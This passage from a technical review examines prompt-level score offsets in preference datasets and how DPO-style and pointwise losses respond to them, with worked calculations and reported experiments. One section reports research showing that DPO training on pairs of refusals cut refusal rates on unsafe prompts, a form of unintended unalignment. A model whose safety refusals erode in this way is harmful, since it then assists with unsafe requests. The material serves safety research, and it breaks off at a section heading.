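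Noisy ratings also lower the ICC, because random errors add variation within prompts. Dividing the ICC by the reliability of the ratings, the share of their variance that isn't noise, corrects for this. HelpSteer has only one rating per response, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reliability estimates from HelpSteer2. The corrected ICC ranged from 0.32 to 0.55, depending on the estimate.

A high ICC may mean only that some prompts are harder than others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated six responses to each of IFEval's 541 prompts and checked them with IFEval's own program. All six passed on 218 prompts and all six failed on 54, so on half the prompts the result didn't vary between responses. Most of this prompt-level offset probably reflects difficulty, because the grading program leaves no room for leniency and the same two small models wrote all the responses.

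The ICC for votes on replies to Reddit posts is more suspect. It was 0.49 on a logarithmic scale but fell to 0.39 after the researchers adjusted for how much exposure each post had received, so some of the offset was an artefact of how many people saw the post. The adjustment doesn't show what caused the rest.

### When the only scores come from a model

If the original ratings are gone, scoring the responses with a reward model and calculating the ICC of those scores can be badly misleading. On HelpSteer2, where the human ratings had an ICC of about zero, the scores of six reward models had ICCs between 0.34 and 0.64.

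Three of the six reward models were trained on comparisons, which don't constrain the offset, so their high ICCs are not very surprising. But the three trained on absolute ratings had ICCs of 0.34, 0.51 and 0.57. A high ICC in a reward model's scores is therefore weak evidence of an offset in the data.

Some of the spread came from mixing single questions with longer conversations. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept only the single questions, the ICC fell for all six models, in one case from 0.64 to 0.45. Response length explained much less, since adjusting for it lowered the ICC by at most 0.05.

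The ICC also depends on how the responses are scored, so ICCs are comparable only if they use the same scale. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a judge, and its most common mark was 5, the top mark. The ICC of its average marks was 0.32, but replacing the marks with ranks raised it to 0.46, even though ranking keeps the responses in the same order.

To find out whether a model's offset reflects quality, a developer can rate some responses by hand and correlate the mean human rating for each prompt with the model's mean score. The two means must come from different responses. Otherwise, agreement about individual responses can look like agreement about prompts, as happened on HelpSteer2. The correlations there were between 0.36 and 0.55 when both means used the same two responses, but within 0.08 of zero when the human rating of one response was compared with the model's score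 for the other.

On HelpSteer, the same precaution gave correlations between 0.22 and 0.31. Human ratings of one half of the responses correlated at 0.38 with human ratings of the other half, so the models' offsets contained a good part of the available quality information.

### Predicting the label from the prompt alone

A classifier trained to predict from the prompt alone whether a response is good can't detect an offset in paired data. Each pair contains one chosen and one rejected response to the same prompt, and the classifier gives the same prediction for both. Exactly one prediction is correct, so its accuracy is 50% whatever the offsets are.

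The test is still worth running on paired data to catch mistakes. If the accuracy isn't 50%, some responses have lost their partners, perhaps because a filter removed long or unsafe ones. An accuracy far below 50% may mean that the developer split pairs, with one response in the training data and the other in the test data. A classifier that memorises "this prompt goes with a good response" will then be wrong about the other response.

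Some datasets instead store the responses as A and B and record which one won. If the order was random, a prompt-only classifier should again do no better than chance. The check is most useful when language models supplied the labels. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked two language models to compare pairs of responses from similar systems, with each pair shown in both orders. One model picked the same response both times on 22% to 27% of prompts, and the other on 8% to 12%. Random guessing would give 50%, so position probably decided many of the choices.

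Unpaired data are different because nothing forces each prompt to have one good and one bad response. Suppose users rate 500 coding answers and 500 medical answers, and mark 80% of the coding answers and 40% of the medical ones as good. Always guessing "good" is right 60% of the time. A prompt-only classifier can guess "good" for coding and "bad" for medicine, which raises its accuracy to 70%. (Some methods for unpaired data use a similar classifier to calculate density-ratio weights, which correct for such imbalances.)

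In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selection test on HelpSteer, a random 30% of the responses would have an average helpfulness of 2.83. Selecting with predictors that gave every response to a prompt the same value produced averages between 3.02 and 3.15, while selecting with the six reward models' full scores produced averages between 3.21 and 3.36. Information about the prompt alone thus provided roughly 40% to 80% of the full scores' improvement over random selection.

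A prompt-only predictor needs a strict test on new prompts because it can easily memorise old ones. Predictions of reward models' average scores from a numerical summary of each prompt explained up to 53% of the variance on the prompts used for fitting, but only 7% to 31% on held-out prompts. Near-duplicates shared between the training and validation sets can hide this memorisation. In HelpSteer2, 99 training pairs started with a message that also opened a conversation in the validation set, so it is safer to split the data by opening message.

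If the predictor succeeds, the next step is to identify which property of the prompts it uses. Prompt length is a good candidate. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split HelpSteer2's single-question prompts at the median length and found that all 17 models they tested gave lower average scores on the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings did not detectably differ between the halves. A developer who labelled responses "good" if they scored above some reward-model threshold would therefore probably label too many answers to long prompts "bad".

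A fixed cut-off can also create offsets between datasets. For five of the six main reward models, a threshold that accepted 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer accepted 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. The difference may reflect better responses in HelpSteer2, but a classifier trained on the merged labels could still do well just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

### Predicting the choice from the responses alone

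To test for cues, a developer can hide the prompt and train a classifier to pick the chosen response from the two, shown in random order. Unlike the prompt-only test, this one can succeed on paired data. It's best to also train the same kind of classifier with the prompt, because the difference in accuracy shows how much the prompt helps.

The features that Movva and colleagues extracted from differences between responses can nearly serve as a baseline that doesn't see the prompt. They predicted preferences somewhat less well than a reward model, but that gap doesn't measure the value of seeing the prompt, because the two predictors differ in many other ways.

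A reader can often tell that a response is bad without seeing the prompt, for instance because its code has a syntax error or its last sentence breaks off. Raters should reject such responses, and a response-only classifier should learn to do the same. High accuracy without the prompt therefore does not show that the preferences are artefacts.

A classifier that sees only the responses can also infer the subject of the prompt. A response about insulin doses almost certainly answers a medical question, so the classifier could learn that longer answers are preferred in medicine without seeing a medical prompt. Response-only accuracy may therefore reflect prompt-dependent cues as well as cues that work across all prompts.

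In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the prompt can be recovered from a response. They trained a decoder to predict a prompt's embedding from a response to it, using 20,000 prompts with four responses each. A low prediction error means the response closely reflects the prompt. They tested the decoder on 300 preference pairs, 100 each for helpfulness, maths and safety.

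Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the chosen responses in a different style, and the original had a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. But the chosen response had a lower error than the rejected one only about half the time. They conclude that their measure captures something separate from the preference labels. The rejected responses in these pairs were therefore mostly about as relevant as the chosen ones, and the preference depended on something other than relevance.

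However, the 50% figure is an average over three kinds of prompt, so it may hide opposite results. Lu and colleagues note that a refusal can look off-topic next to a harmful answer that addresses the request. If chosen responses had the higher error on safety prompts and the lower error on helpfulness prompts, the average could still be close to 50%. Their theory also assumes that artefacts are independent of the prompt, which rules out prompt-dependent cues.

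A developer who already has a reward model can test it by removing information from the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) does this for maths by truncating the question and measuring how much the solutions' scores change. Small changes would mean that the scores depend mainly on the text of the solution. That might be a serious fault, or it might be reasonable, since a long solution usually restates the numbers it needs.

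Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced every prompt with the same instruction, such as "Please respond." The offsets remained on HelpSteer2, with ICCs between 0.44 and 0.59 for the six reward models, because responses to the same original question resemble each other.

On HelpSteer, the models' offsets were about as large with the fixed instruction as before, but the correlation across prompts between the models' average scores and the average human ratings fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The researchers caution that some of the fall could be due to unfamiliarity, since the fixed instruction may be unlike the inputs the models were trained on.

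It also helps to start with a classifier that has very little input. Suppose a classifier predicts 62% of the choices from length alone, 68% from the full responses, and 70% from the responses with their prompts. Length would then be enough to gain 12 of the 20 percentage points above chance. This should make a developer suspect a length bias, but better answers may also be longer. The next step is to check whether length has the same effect on different kinds of prompt.

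### Comparing features within each type of prompt

A developer can start by sorting the prompts into types and comparing the average features of chosen and rejected responses within each type. Length and formatting are easy to measure. Agreement with the user's stated opinion is harder, but a person or a language model can label it. The developer should define the types from the prompts alone, before looking at the preference labels, because it's easy to find a striking pattern by redrawing the types afterward.

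The following table uses invented numbers to show why pooled averages are not enough. Each gap is the value for chosen responses minus the value for rejected ones. The list gap uses the share of responses that contain a bulleted list, and the agreement gap uses the share that agree with the user.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Length gap | Longer answer wins | List gap | Agreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
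| Medical question | 400 | +60 words | 80% | +15 points | −6 points |
| Request for an opinion | 600 | −40 words | 30% | −10 points | +14 points |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 0 words | 50% | 0 points | +6 points |

The raters preferred long, list-heavy answers to medical questions, but short answers with few lists when users asked for an opinion. On medical questions, they also preferred responses that disagreed with the user, perhaps because some users had guessed the wrong diagnosis. Pooling the figures cancels out the preferences about length and lists and makes the raters appear to mildly prefer agreement.

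These gaps don't show which feature matters, because long answers are more likely to contain lists. A regression can estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. For paired data, a suitable model is

log-odds(y₁ wins) = Σₖ (βₖ + γₖ,ₜ) · [fₖ(y₁) − fₖ(y₂)]

Here fₖ(y) is the value of feature k for response y, and t is the prompt's type. The coefficient βₖ is the feature's effect on a baseline type, for which γ is zero, and γₖ,ₜ is the difference between that effect and the effect on type t. These feature-type interaction terms are direct estimates of prompt-dependent cues. The model is a form of Bradley-Terry in which the score is a weighted sum of features.

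The length difference in the table can be coded as +1 when the first response is longer and −1 when it is shorter. A regression without interactions then gives length a coefficient of zero. With interactions, and with opinion requests as the baseline, the length coefficient is β = log(30/70), or about −0.85, and the interaction coefficient for medical questions is 2.23. Their sum is log(80/20), the log-odds that the longer answer is preferred on medical questions.

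The equation has no separate term for prompt type because that term would cancel, as the prompt offset does. Adding a constant still makes sense when the response order is random, because it shows whether raters favoured the first position.

For unpaired data, the regression predicts whether a single response is good, and each type of prompt needs its own constant. Without one, an offset between prompt types can look like the effect of a cue such as length. Suppose coding answers tend to be long and users like most of them, while medical answers are short and users dislike many of them. Length would then appear to help even if it made no difference within either subject.

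The results also depend on how the developer divides the prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models' average scores differed by up to 0.39 standard deviations between short and long prompts, but by less than 0.15 between the halves of two splits by topic. A developer who had split the prompts only by topic would have missed most of the difference. Very fine categories, on the other hand, can show differences that are due to chance. In a group of 100 pairs, the share of wins for longer answers has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a true 50% could easily show up as 58%. With 20 prompt types and three features, there are 60 estimates, and about three will pass a 5% significance test by chance. Any interaction that would affect the choice of loss should therefore also appear in prompts the developer set aside.

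Even a reliable interaction may reflect quality that the regression doesn't include. If longer medical answers are more often correct, the regression will attribute the effect of correctness to length. Adding correctness ratings helps, but only as far as the ratings capture what matters. On HelpSteer2, five human ratings, including helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, together explained only 31% to 42% of the variation in reward models' scores within prompts. Some of the rest is probably noise or bias, but some may be quality that the five ratings missed. Separating these requires an experiment that either changes one feature of a response while keeping its content fixed or pairs responses with mismatched prompts.

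## What each loss does when both scores for a prompt shift together

If these checks reveal large prompt offsets in a dataset, whether they matter for training depends on how the loss changes when both scores for a prompt rise or fall by the same amount. A few lines of calculus are enough to work this out for any given loss, but not to fully predict what a trained model will do, because a model can't move its scores independently. If the loss doesn't depend on the shared level, good responses can also lose most of their probability.

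### The total score gradient

Let L(x) be the loss summed over all the pairs for prompt x. Gorbatovski and colleagues define the total score gradient as the sum of its derivatives with respect to the scores of that prompt's responses:

G(x) = Σ_y ∂L(x)/∂r(x, y)

Adding a small ε to every score raises the prompt offset by ε and changes the loss by about ε · G(x). Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the offset down when G(x) is positive and up when G(x) is negative. When G(x) is zero, the loss has no direct effect on the offset.

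For a pairwise loss φ(r_w − r_l), the derivative is φ′(r_w − r_l) with respect to the chosen score and −φ′(r_w − r_l) with respect to the rejected one. These add up to zero for any φ and any scores. The same holds when a prompt has several pairs, even if a response wins some and loses others, because each pair adds an amount to one response's derivative and subtracts the same amount from another's.

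Conversely, if the two partial derivatives of a smooth loss sum to zero at every pair of scores, the loss depends only on the difference between the scores. A developer can therefore classify an unfamiliar loss by adding the same constant to both scores and checking whether the loss changes.

For a pointwise loss ψ₊(r_w) + ψ₋(r_l), one pair contributes

ψ₊′(r_w) + ψ₋′(r_l)

This can be zero at particular scores. For it to be zero at all scores, the two slopes must be constant and opposite. Only the straight-line loss −k(r_w − r_l) meets that condition, and it is also pairwise.

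The plain pointwise loss, −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l), is the sum of two binary cross-entropies, one for each response. Its derivatives with respect to the two scores add up to σ(r_w) + σ(r_l) − 1, which is zero only when r_w = −r_l, so that the offset is zero. The table compares this loss with DPO for two prompts with the same score gap, with β = 1.

| Loss | Scores (chosen, rejected) | Offset | Derivative for chosen | Derivative for rejected | Total |
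|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2, 1 | 1.5 | −0.27 | +0.27 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | −0.27 | +0.27 | 0 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 2, 1 | 1.5 | −0.12 | +0.73 | +0.61 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | −0.38 | +0.38 | 0 |

DPO's derivatives are the same for both prompts. For binary cross-entropy, the derivatives at (2, 1) combine a downward push of 0.31 on both scores with a push of 0.43 that raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score. As a result, the chosen score rises slowly, the rejected score falls quickly, and their average falls.

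It's possible to isolate the part of binary cross-entropy that depends on the offset. For any two scores,

−log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l) = −log σ(r_w − r_l) − log[σ(r_w)σ(−r_l) + σ(r_l)σ(−r_w)]

Gorbatovski and colleagues prove a version of this when they compare ORPO with ASFT. The first term on the right is the DPO loss. If we read σ(r) as the probability that a response is good, and treat the two responses as independent, the bracket is the probability that exactly one of them is good. Binary cross-entropy is DPO plus a penalty that grows as this probability falls. The penalty is 1.13 of the total loss of 1.44 at (2, 1), and 0.63 of 0.95 at (0.5, −0.5).

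### Eight losses compared

The eight losses use three kinds of score. In the table below, s is log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], which is the implicit reward before multiplying by β. SimPO uses m, the average log-probability per token. ORPO and ASFT use o = log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. β is 1 in the last three columns.

| Loss | Formula for one pair | Total score gradient | At (2, 1) | At (0.5, −0.5) |
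|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βs_w − βs_l) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | (s_w − s_l − 1/(2β))² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SimPO | −log σ(βm_w − βm_l − γ) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ORPO, alignment term | −log σ(o_w − o_l) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ASFT, alignment term | −log σ(o_w) − log σ(−o_l) | σ(o_w) + σ(o_l) − 1 | +0.61 | 0 |
| NCA | −log σ(βs_w) − ½ log σ(−βs_w) − ½ log σ(−βs_l) | 1.5σ(s_w) + 0.5σ(s_l) − 1 | +0.69 | +0.12 |
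| APO-Zero | −σ(βs_w) + σ(βs_l) | σ(s_l)σ(−s_l) − σ(s_w)σ(−s_w) | +0.09 | 0 |
| Cal-DPO | −log σ(s_w − s_l) + (s_w − 1/(2β))² + (s_l + 1/(2β))² | 2(s_w + s_l) | +6.00 | 0 |

Only the sign of the total can be compared between rows, because the losses have different scales. SimPO's score is a log-probability, which can't exceed zero, so the pair (2, 1) can't occur for SimPO, although the total would be zero anyway.

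Losses with a total of zero can still train the gap between the chosen and rejected scores differently. With β at 1, IPO's target gap is 0.5. Both example pairs have a gap of 1, so IPO brings their scores closer while DPO pushes them further apart. SimPO's loss becomes small only when the chosen score exceeds the rejected score by more than the margin γ.

ORPO's total is zero only for its alignment term. The published method adds a supervised fine-tuning term, −log π(y_w | x), which rewards a high probability for the chosen response. If that probability is length-normalised as above, the full loss has a total of −(1 − p_w), which pushes the offset up. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised term into a separate training stage before comparing the losses, so their ORPO results apply only to the alignment term.

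ASFT's total simplifies to p_w + p_l − 1, which measures how predictable the two responses are. If the tokens in two pieces of code have typical probabilities of 0.7, the total is +0.4 and ASFT pushes both scores down. If the tokens in two poems have typical probabilities of 0.3, the total is −0.4 and ASFT pushes both scores up. Neither effect depends on the quality of the responses. Losses that use a reference model avoid this at the start of training, because every s is then zero and so are their totals in the table.

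NCA is the clearest case of a loss that can push both scores down. Its derivative for the chosen score is 1.5σ(s_w) − 1, which is positive when s_w exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. When the chosen score is 2 and the rejected score is 1, the derivatives are +0.32 and +0.37, so training lowers both scores.

APO-Zero always pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, but by different amounts. The net effect moves the offset towards zero when the chosen score is higher than the rejected one, and away from zero when it is lower. For example, with a chosen score of 1 and a rejected score of 2, the gradients of the loss with respect to the two scores sum to −0.09, so gradient descent increases the already positive offset.

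Gorbatovski and colleagues list Cal-DPO as an example of the separable form ψ₊(r_w) + ψ₋(r_l), but their own formula for it doesn't fit. In a separable loss, the slope for one score can't depend on the other score. Cal-DPO's first term contains s_w − s_l inside a logarithm, so its slope for s_w changes whenever s_l does. The squared terms nevertheless make the loss sensitive to the offset b = (s_w + s_l)/2, as a rearrangement shows:

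(s_w − 1/(2β))² + (s_l + 1/(2β))² = 2b² + ½(s_w − s_l − 1/β)²

Cal-DPO is therefore a pairwise loss plus the penalty 2b². At (2, 1) this penalty is 4.5.

The strength of the push also depends on β. When β is small, the curves for DPO, binary cross-entropy, NCA and APO-Zero are all nearly straight over the range of scores that training reaches, and a straight-line loss's pushes on the two scores add up to zero. In a search over settings for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best NCA results with β at 0.0003. If both log-probabilities then rise by 50 from the reference model, NCA's shared downward push on each score is about 0.004, compared with about 0.25 for the push that separates the scores. At this setting, log-probabilities would have to move by many hundreds before the offset had much influence. Knowing only that a tuned loss is pointwise therefore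 gives little indication of how strongly it acts on offsets.

### Scores that cannot move freely

Gorbatovski and colleagues note that the total score gradient describes a hypothetical shift, and that a model trained with a pairwise loss could still change its offsets as a side effect of changing the gaps.

One reason is that probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has one-token answers, and the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.6, the rejected one 0.1, and all others together 0.3. A DPO step raises the chosen answer's logit (its raw value before conversion to a probability) by 0.1 and lowers the rejected answer's by 0.1. The chosen log-probability then rises by only 0.05, while the rejected one falls by 0.15, so the offset goes down even though DPO's total is zero.

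Scores also have an upper limit, because a log-probability cannot exceed 0. In the egg example, the answer "Ten minutes." had a log-probability of −6 under the reference model, so its s can never exceed 6. For Cal-DPO, the best β in the same 8-billion-parameter search was again 0.0003, which puts the target for the chosen response at about +1,667. Few responses could reach that. The rejected response's target of −1,667 doesn't have this problem, because log-probabilities have no lower limit.

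The other reason is that all responses share the model's parameters. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning lists of how much each would change if each parameter increased slightly. To a first approximation, one DPO step on a pair changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

chosen: g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l

rejected: g_w · g_l − g_l · g_l

The product g_w · g_l is large and positive when the same parameter changes would make both responses more probable. If g_w · g_w is 1, g_l · g_l is 4 and g_w · g_l is 1.5, the chosen log-probability falls by 0.5 units and the rejected one by 2.5. The gap grows by 2, so the loss improves even though both responses become less probable.

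If every response had its own logit, as in the one-token example, a DPO step would always raise the chosen response's probability. The probability falls here because the two responses overlap inside the network.

### How chosen responses lose probability

Several groups had noticed chosen responses becoming less probable during DPO training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement and studied where the lost probability goes. They call the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

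In their simplest experiment, a model has to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. After brief supervised fine-tuning on the preferred token, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt. Four of the results follow, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Each shows the preferred token's probability before training and at the end of its largest drop.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Before | After | Tokens that gained |
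|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | "Sure" in other forms, but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it say "Yes". This can happen even with a single prompt and one-token answers, so neither conflicting examples nor long responses can be the cause. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the vectors the network uses to represent tokens. The DPO update points along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Subtracting one from the other cancels much of what the two words have in common, which probably includes negation, and what remains can point towards unrelated or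 opposite words.

For longer responses, they derive a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. Let H_w be the sum of the network's internal vectors at each position of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

This has the same form as the condition under which a DPO step lowers the chosen response's probability, but uses the model's internal vectors instead of gradients. A developer can compute it for a whole dataset without training, by running the model once on each response.

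Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score by training models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with low, medium and high scores. In every model, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores. In the group with the lowest scores, the chosen responses became more probable. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, nor the similarity of the responses' final internal vectors predicted the fall.

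In the pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. The internal vectors of current models nearly all point in broadly similar directions, so a longer rejected response adds more to H_w · H_l. In a dataset where short answers win on one type of prompt and long answers on another, the chosen responses on the first type are therefore at greater risk of losing probability, even though DPO uses the same formula for both.

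The most serious result is a drop in refusals of unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses to prompts from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. They labelled refusals as better than compliance and used a reward model to break ties. The models were already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After DPO training on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

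These prompts have a real offset because both responses are good. The labels show only which refusal was slightly better. DPO lowers its loss by separating the two, and nothing in the loss reflects that both refusals are better than compliance. This is the strongest evidence against treating indifference to offsets as harmless. It doesn't show that a pointwise loss would have done better, since the experiments used DPO and IPO. Razin and colleagues also think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO usually improves results.

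Filtering the data solved the problem in this experiment. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals declined again when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the decline, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Filtering mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two compliant responses. Its drawback is that a developer has to discard at least 85% of the pairs.

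### Why labelled pairs leave the level open

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, argue that the problem lies in applying DPO to only the recorded responses. Their argument starts from a way of splitting the DPO loss in two. For a single labelled pair with gap z = r_w − r_l, it reads

−log σ(z) = −½z + D(z) + log 2

where D(z) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(z). At a gap of 1, the loss of 0.31 is −0.50 + 0.12 + 0.69.

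Guo and colleagues call the first term the optimizer. It raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one with constant strength. The second term is a regularizer, which pulls the gap back towards zero and grows as the gap does. In the general version, they imagine drawing responses from a distribution μ. Each response then has a preference value s(y), its chance of beating a randomly drawn response minus one half, and the loss becomes

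−β E[s(y) log π(y)] + ½ E[D(r(y₁) − r(y₂))]

Only the optimizer uses preference labels. The regularizer just compares scores, so it could include responses that nobody has rated. If it covers every possible response, it is zero only when the model matches the reference model exactly, so it fixes the level of the scores as well as the gaps between them. Ordinary DPO applies the regularizer only to the recorded pair, so adding a constant to both scores doesn't change it. Guo and colleagues call the result likelihood underdetermination.

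Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so the method groups all the unrecorded ones into a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the recorded responses. PRO-P, the version for paired data, then treats each recorded response as tied with the hyper response. The hyper response has almost all of the probability under both models, so its score stays close to zero, and the added ties pull each recorded score towards zero too.

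PRO-P helps clarify the theorem about pairwise losses. It consists entirely of comparisons, so its total is zero over all three items, but not over the two recorded responses alone. With the hyper response's score fixed at zero, PRO-P's total for a single pair is a multiple of σ(r_w) + σ(r_l) − 1, which is the total for binary cross-entropy. Comparing the pair with something outside it affects the offset in much the same way as a pointwise loss does.

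Guo and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-6.9B, trained on the helpful and harmless data. With β at 0.1, the DPO model's responses became much longer during training, and its win rate against the dataset's chosen responses fell. Both measures stayed steady for PRO-P. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which uses unpaired feedback and scores responses separately, also drifted. Its average response length rose from 113.6 to 235.6, and its win rate dropped by 6.64%. Avoiding comparisons therefore did not prevent the drift. Growing length is only an indirect sign of underdetermination, because a dataset can also reward long answers.

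On Mistral-7B trained with UltraFeedback, the researchers compared the methods' best results over a range of β values:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | IFEval | ARC (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.4 | 19.2 | 61.8 |
| NCA | 17.2 | 26.4 | 58.6 |
| PRO-P | 20.2 | 29.0 | 61.3 |

PRO-P roughly matched or beat the better of the other two. Its advantage over DPO is largest on IFEval, which has no judge whose preference for long answers could explain the gap. But PRO-P's developers ran these tests themselves, on one model.

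### Anchors and what they cost

Other remedies anchor the scores by changing the loss so that their level matters. This can't stop displacement from starting. When every score is zero, DPO and binary cross-entropy have the same derivatives, −0.5 for the chosen score and +0.5 for the rejected one. The derivatives of NCA, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO are also equal and opposite at that point, though their sizes differ. Once the scores have moved, the losses act on them differently.

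Suppose training has lowered a pair's scores to (−5, −8), with β at 1. The gap is already 3, so DPO pushes the chosen score up with a strength of only 0.05. The strength is 0.99 for binary cross-entropy and NCA, and about 11 for Cal-DPO. For APO-Zero it is 0.007, because its curve is almost flat at low scores. The "anchored" in its name is therefore a little misleading for a pair in this state, although small values of β make such low scores unlikely.

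DPO-Shift takes a simpler approach. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected score by a factor f slightly below 1:

loss = −log σ(r_w − f · r_l)

For DPO-Shift, the total is −(1 − f) · σ(f · r_l − r_w). Because this is negative at any scores, the loss always pushes the offset up, unlike Cal-DPO, which stops at a particular level. At (2, 1) with f = 0.9, DPO-Shift's total is only −0.02.

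Yang and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, one step of DPO-Shift changes the chosen log-probability by (1 − f)u₁ more than a step of DPO does. The term u₁ is a weighted average of the product g_w · g_l. On the UltraFeedback test set, they found that it was positive for 71.4% of pairs. The two responses in many pairs are similar. In one of their examples, "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" beats "Dan got coke out of the cooler." The drawback is that DPO-Shift usually makes less progress than DPO in ranking the chosen response first. The theorem's term for this difference was negative for 81.7% of pairs.

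The benefit in practice depended on f. With f at 0.95, perplexity on the chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and lower is better. But the same f gave no improvement over DPO on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality scored out of 10. Llama 3-8B scored 6.44 with it and 6.51 with DPO, while Qwen 2-7B scored 6.88 with both. A large increase in the probability of the chosen responses therefore need not produce better answers. Llama scored 6.74 with f at 0.9 and 6.12 with f at 0.5. When Yang and colleagues set f to 1.05, which pushes the offset down, the model soon produced unreadable text.

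Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, vary the factor from pair to pair. They leave the rejected score nearly unchanged while the response is still fairly probable, and shrink it once the response has become very improbable. The factor is

g = σ(50 · (q − 0.10))

where q is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. At q = 0.20 the factor is 0.99, at 0.10 it is 0.5, and at 0.02 it is 0.02. Training treats g as a fixed number at each step, so the model can't lower the loss by manipulating it.

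The gate weakens the downward push on the rejected response and keeps the upward push on the chosen one from fading. If the chosen score is 0 and the rejected score is −3, the gap is 3, and DPO pushes the chosen score up with a strength of 0.05. With g at 0.02, the effective gap is 0.06 and the strength is 0.49, about ten times as large.

Mouiche and Bahi compared several remedies on Pythia-410M, a small model, using 5,000 pairs from the helpful and harmless data. The table gives changes in log-probability relative to the model after supervised fine-tuning. "Unrelated responses" are any responses other than the chosen one, the rejected one and variants of either.

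| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen response | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Under DPO, the chosen response lost almost 12 units while the model's most probable output gained 5.85, so probability was concentrating on what the model already favoured. DPO-Shift barely helped here, which is consistent with its small total when f is close to 1.

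IPO is a pairwise loss with a total of zero, yet its chosen responses lost less than one unit. Its target limits how far apart the scores need to be, so it stops widening the gap before the side effects become large. Displacement therefore depends on how strongly and how long a loss widens the gap, as well as on whether it responds to the offset. For a developer who wants to keep a pairwise loss, limiting the gap may be easier than adding an anchor.

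Every method that prevented most of the fall also produced a gap little more than half as large as DPO's. Mouiche and Bahi argue that the smaller gap doesn't mean weaker learning, because much of DPO's gap comes from suppressing rejected responses that were already improbable. That's plausible, but average gaps don't show how many pairs a model ranks correctly. Yang and colleagues measured ranking accuracy and found that it fell steadily as they lowered f.

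Gating also requires tuning thresholds. In a variant with more supervised fine-tuning and a threshold of 0.03 instead of 0.10, the gate hardly activated on Pythia-410M and the chosen responses still lost 5.42 units. Cal-DPO and the other pointwise losses may also lead to lower benchmark scores, since they trailed the pairwise losses on some of the larger models that Gorbatovski and colleagues trained.

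An anchor also needs a level to hold the scores at, and binary labels don't supply one for each prompt. Cal-DPO pulls the average of every pair towards zero, the reference model's level. BCO moves this zero point, but uses a single value for all prompts. For the pairs of refusals, zero is a safer level than the one DPO reached, but a model should probably give both refusals more probability than the reference model did. For two poor answers to a hard proof, it should give both less. A developer who kept the original ratings could use them to distinguish these prompts.

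## Pairwise and pointwise losses compared in trained models

A push on the offsets might help a model, hurt it or make no difference, and the only way to find out is to train models. Most published comparisons don't settle this, because each new loss tends to come with its own data, learning rate and training stages. Gorbatovski and colleagues removed most of these differences by training five language models with the same eight losses under one recipe. Pairwise losses usually did better, which the researchers think is because pointwise losses use part of a model's capacity to remove offsets. The result is fairly well supported for the kind of data they used, but the explanation is much less certain.

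### One recipe for eight losses

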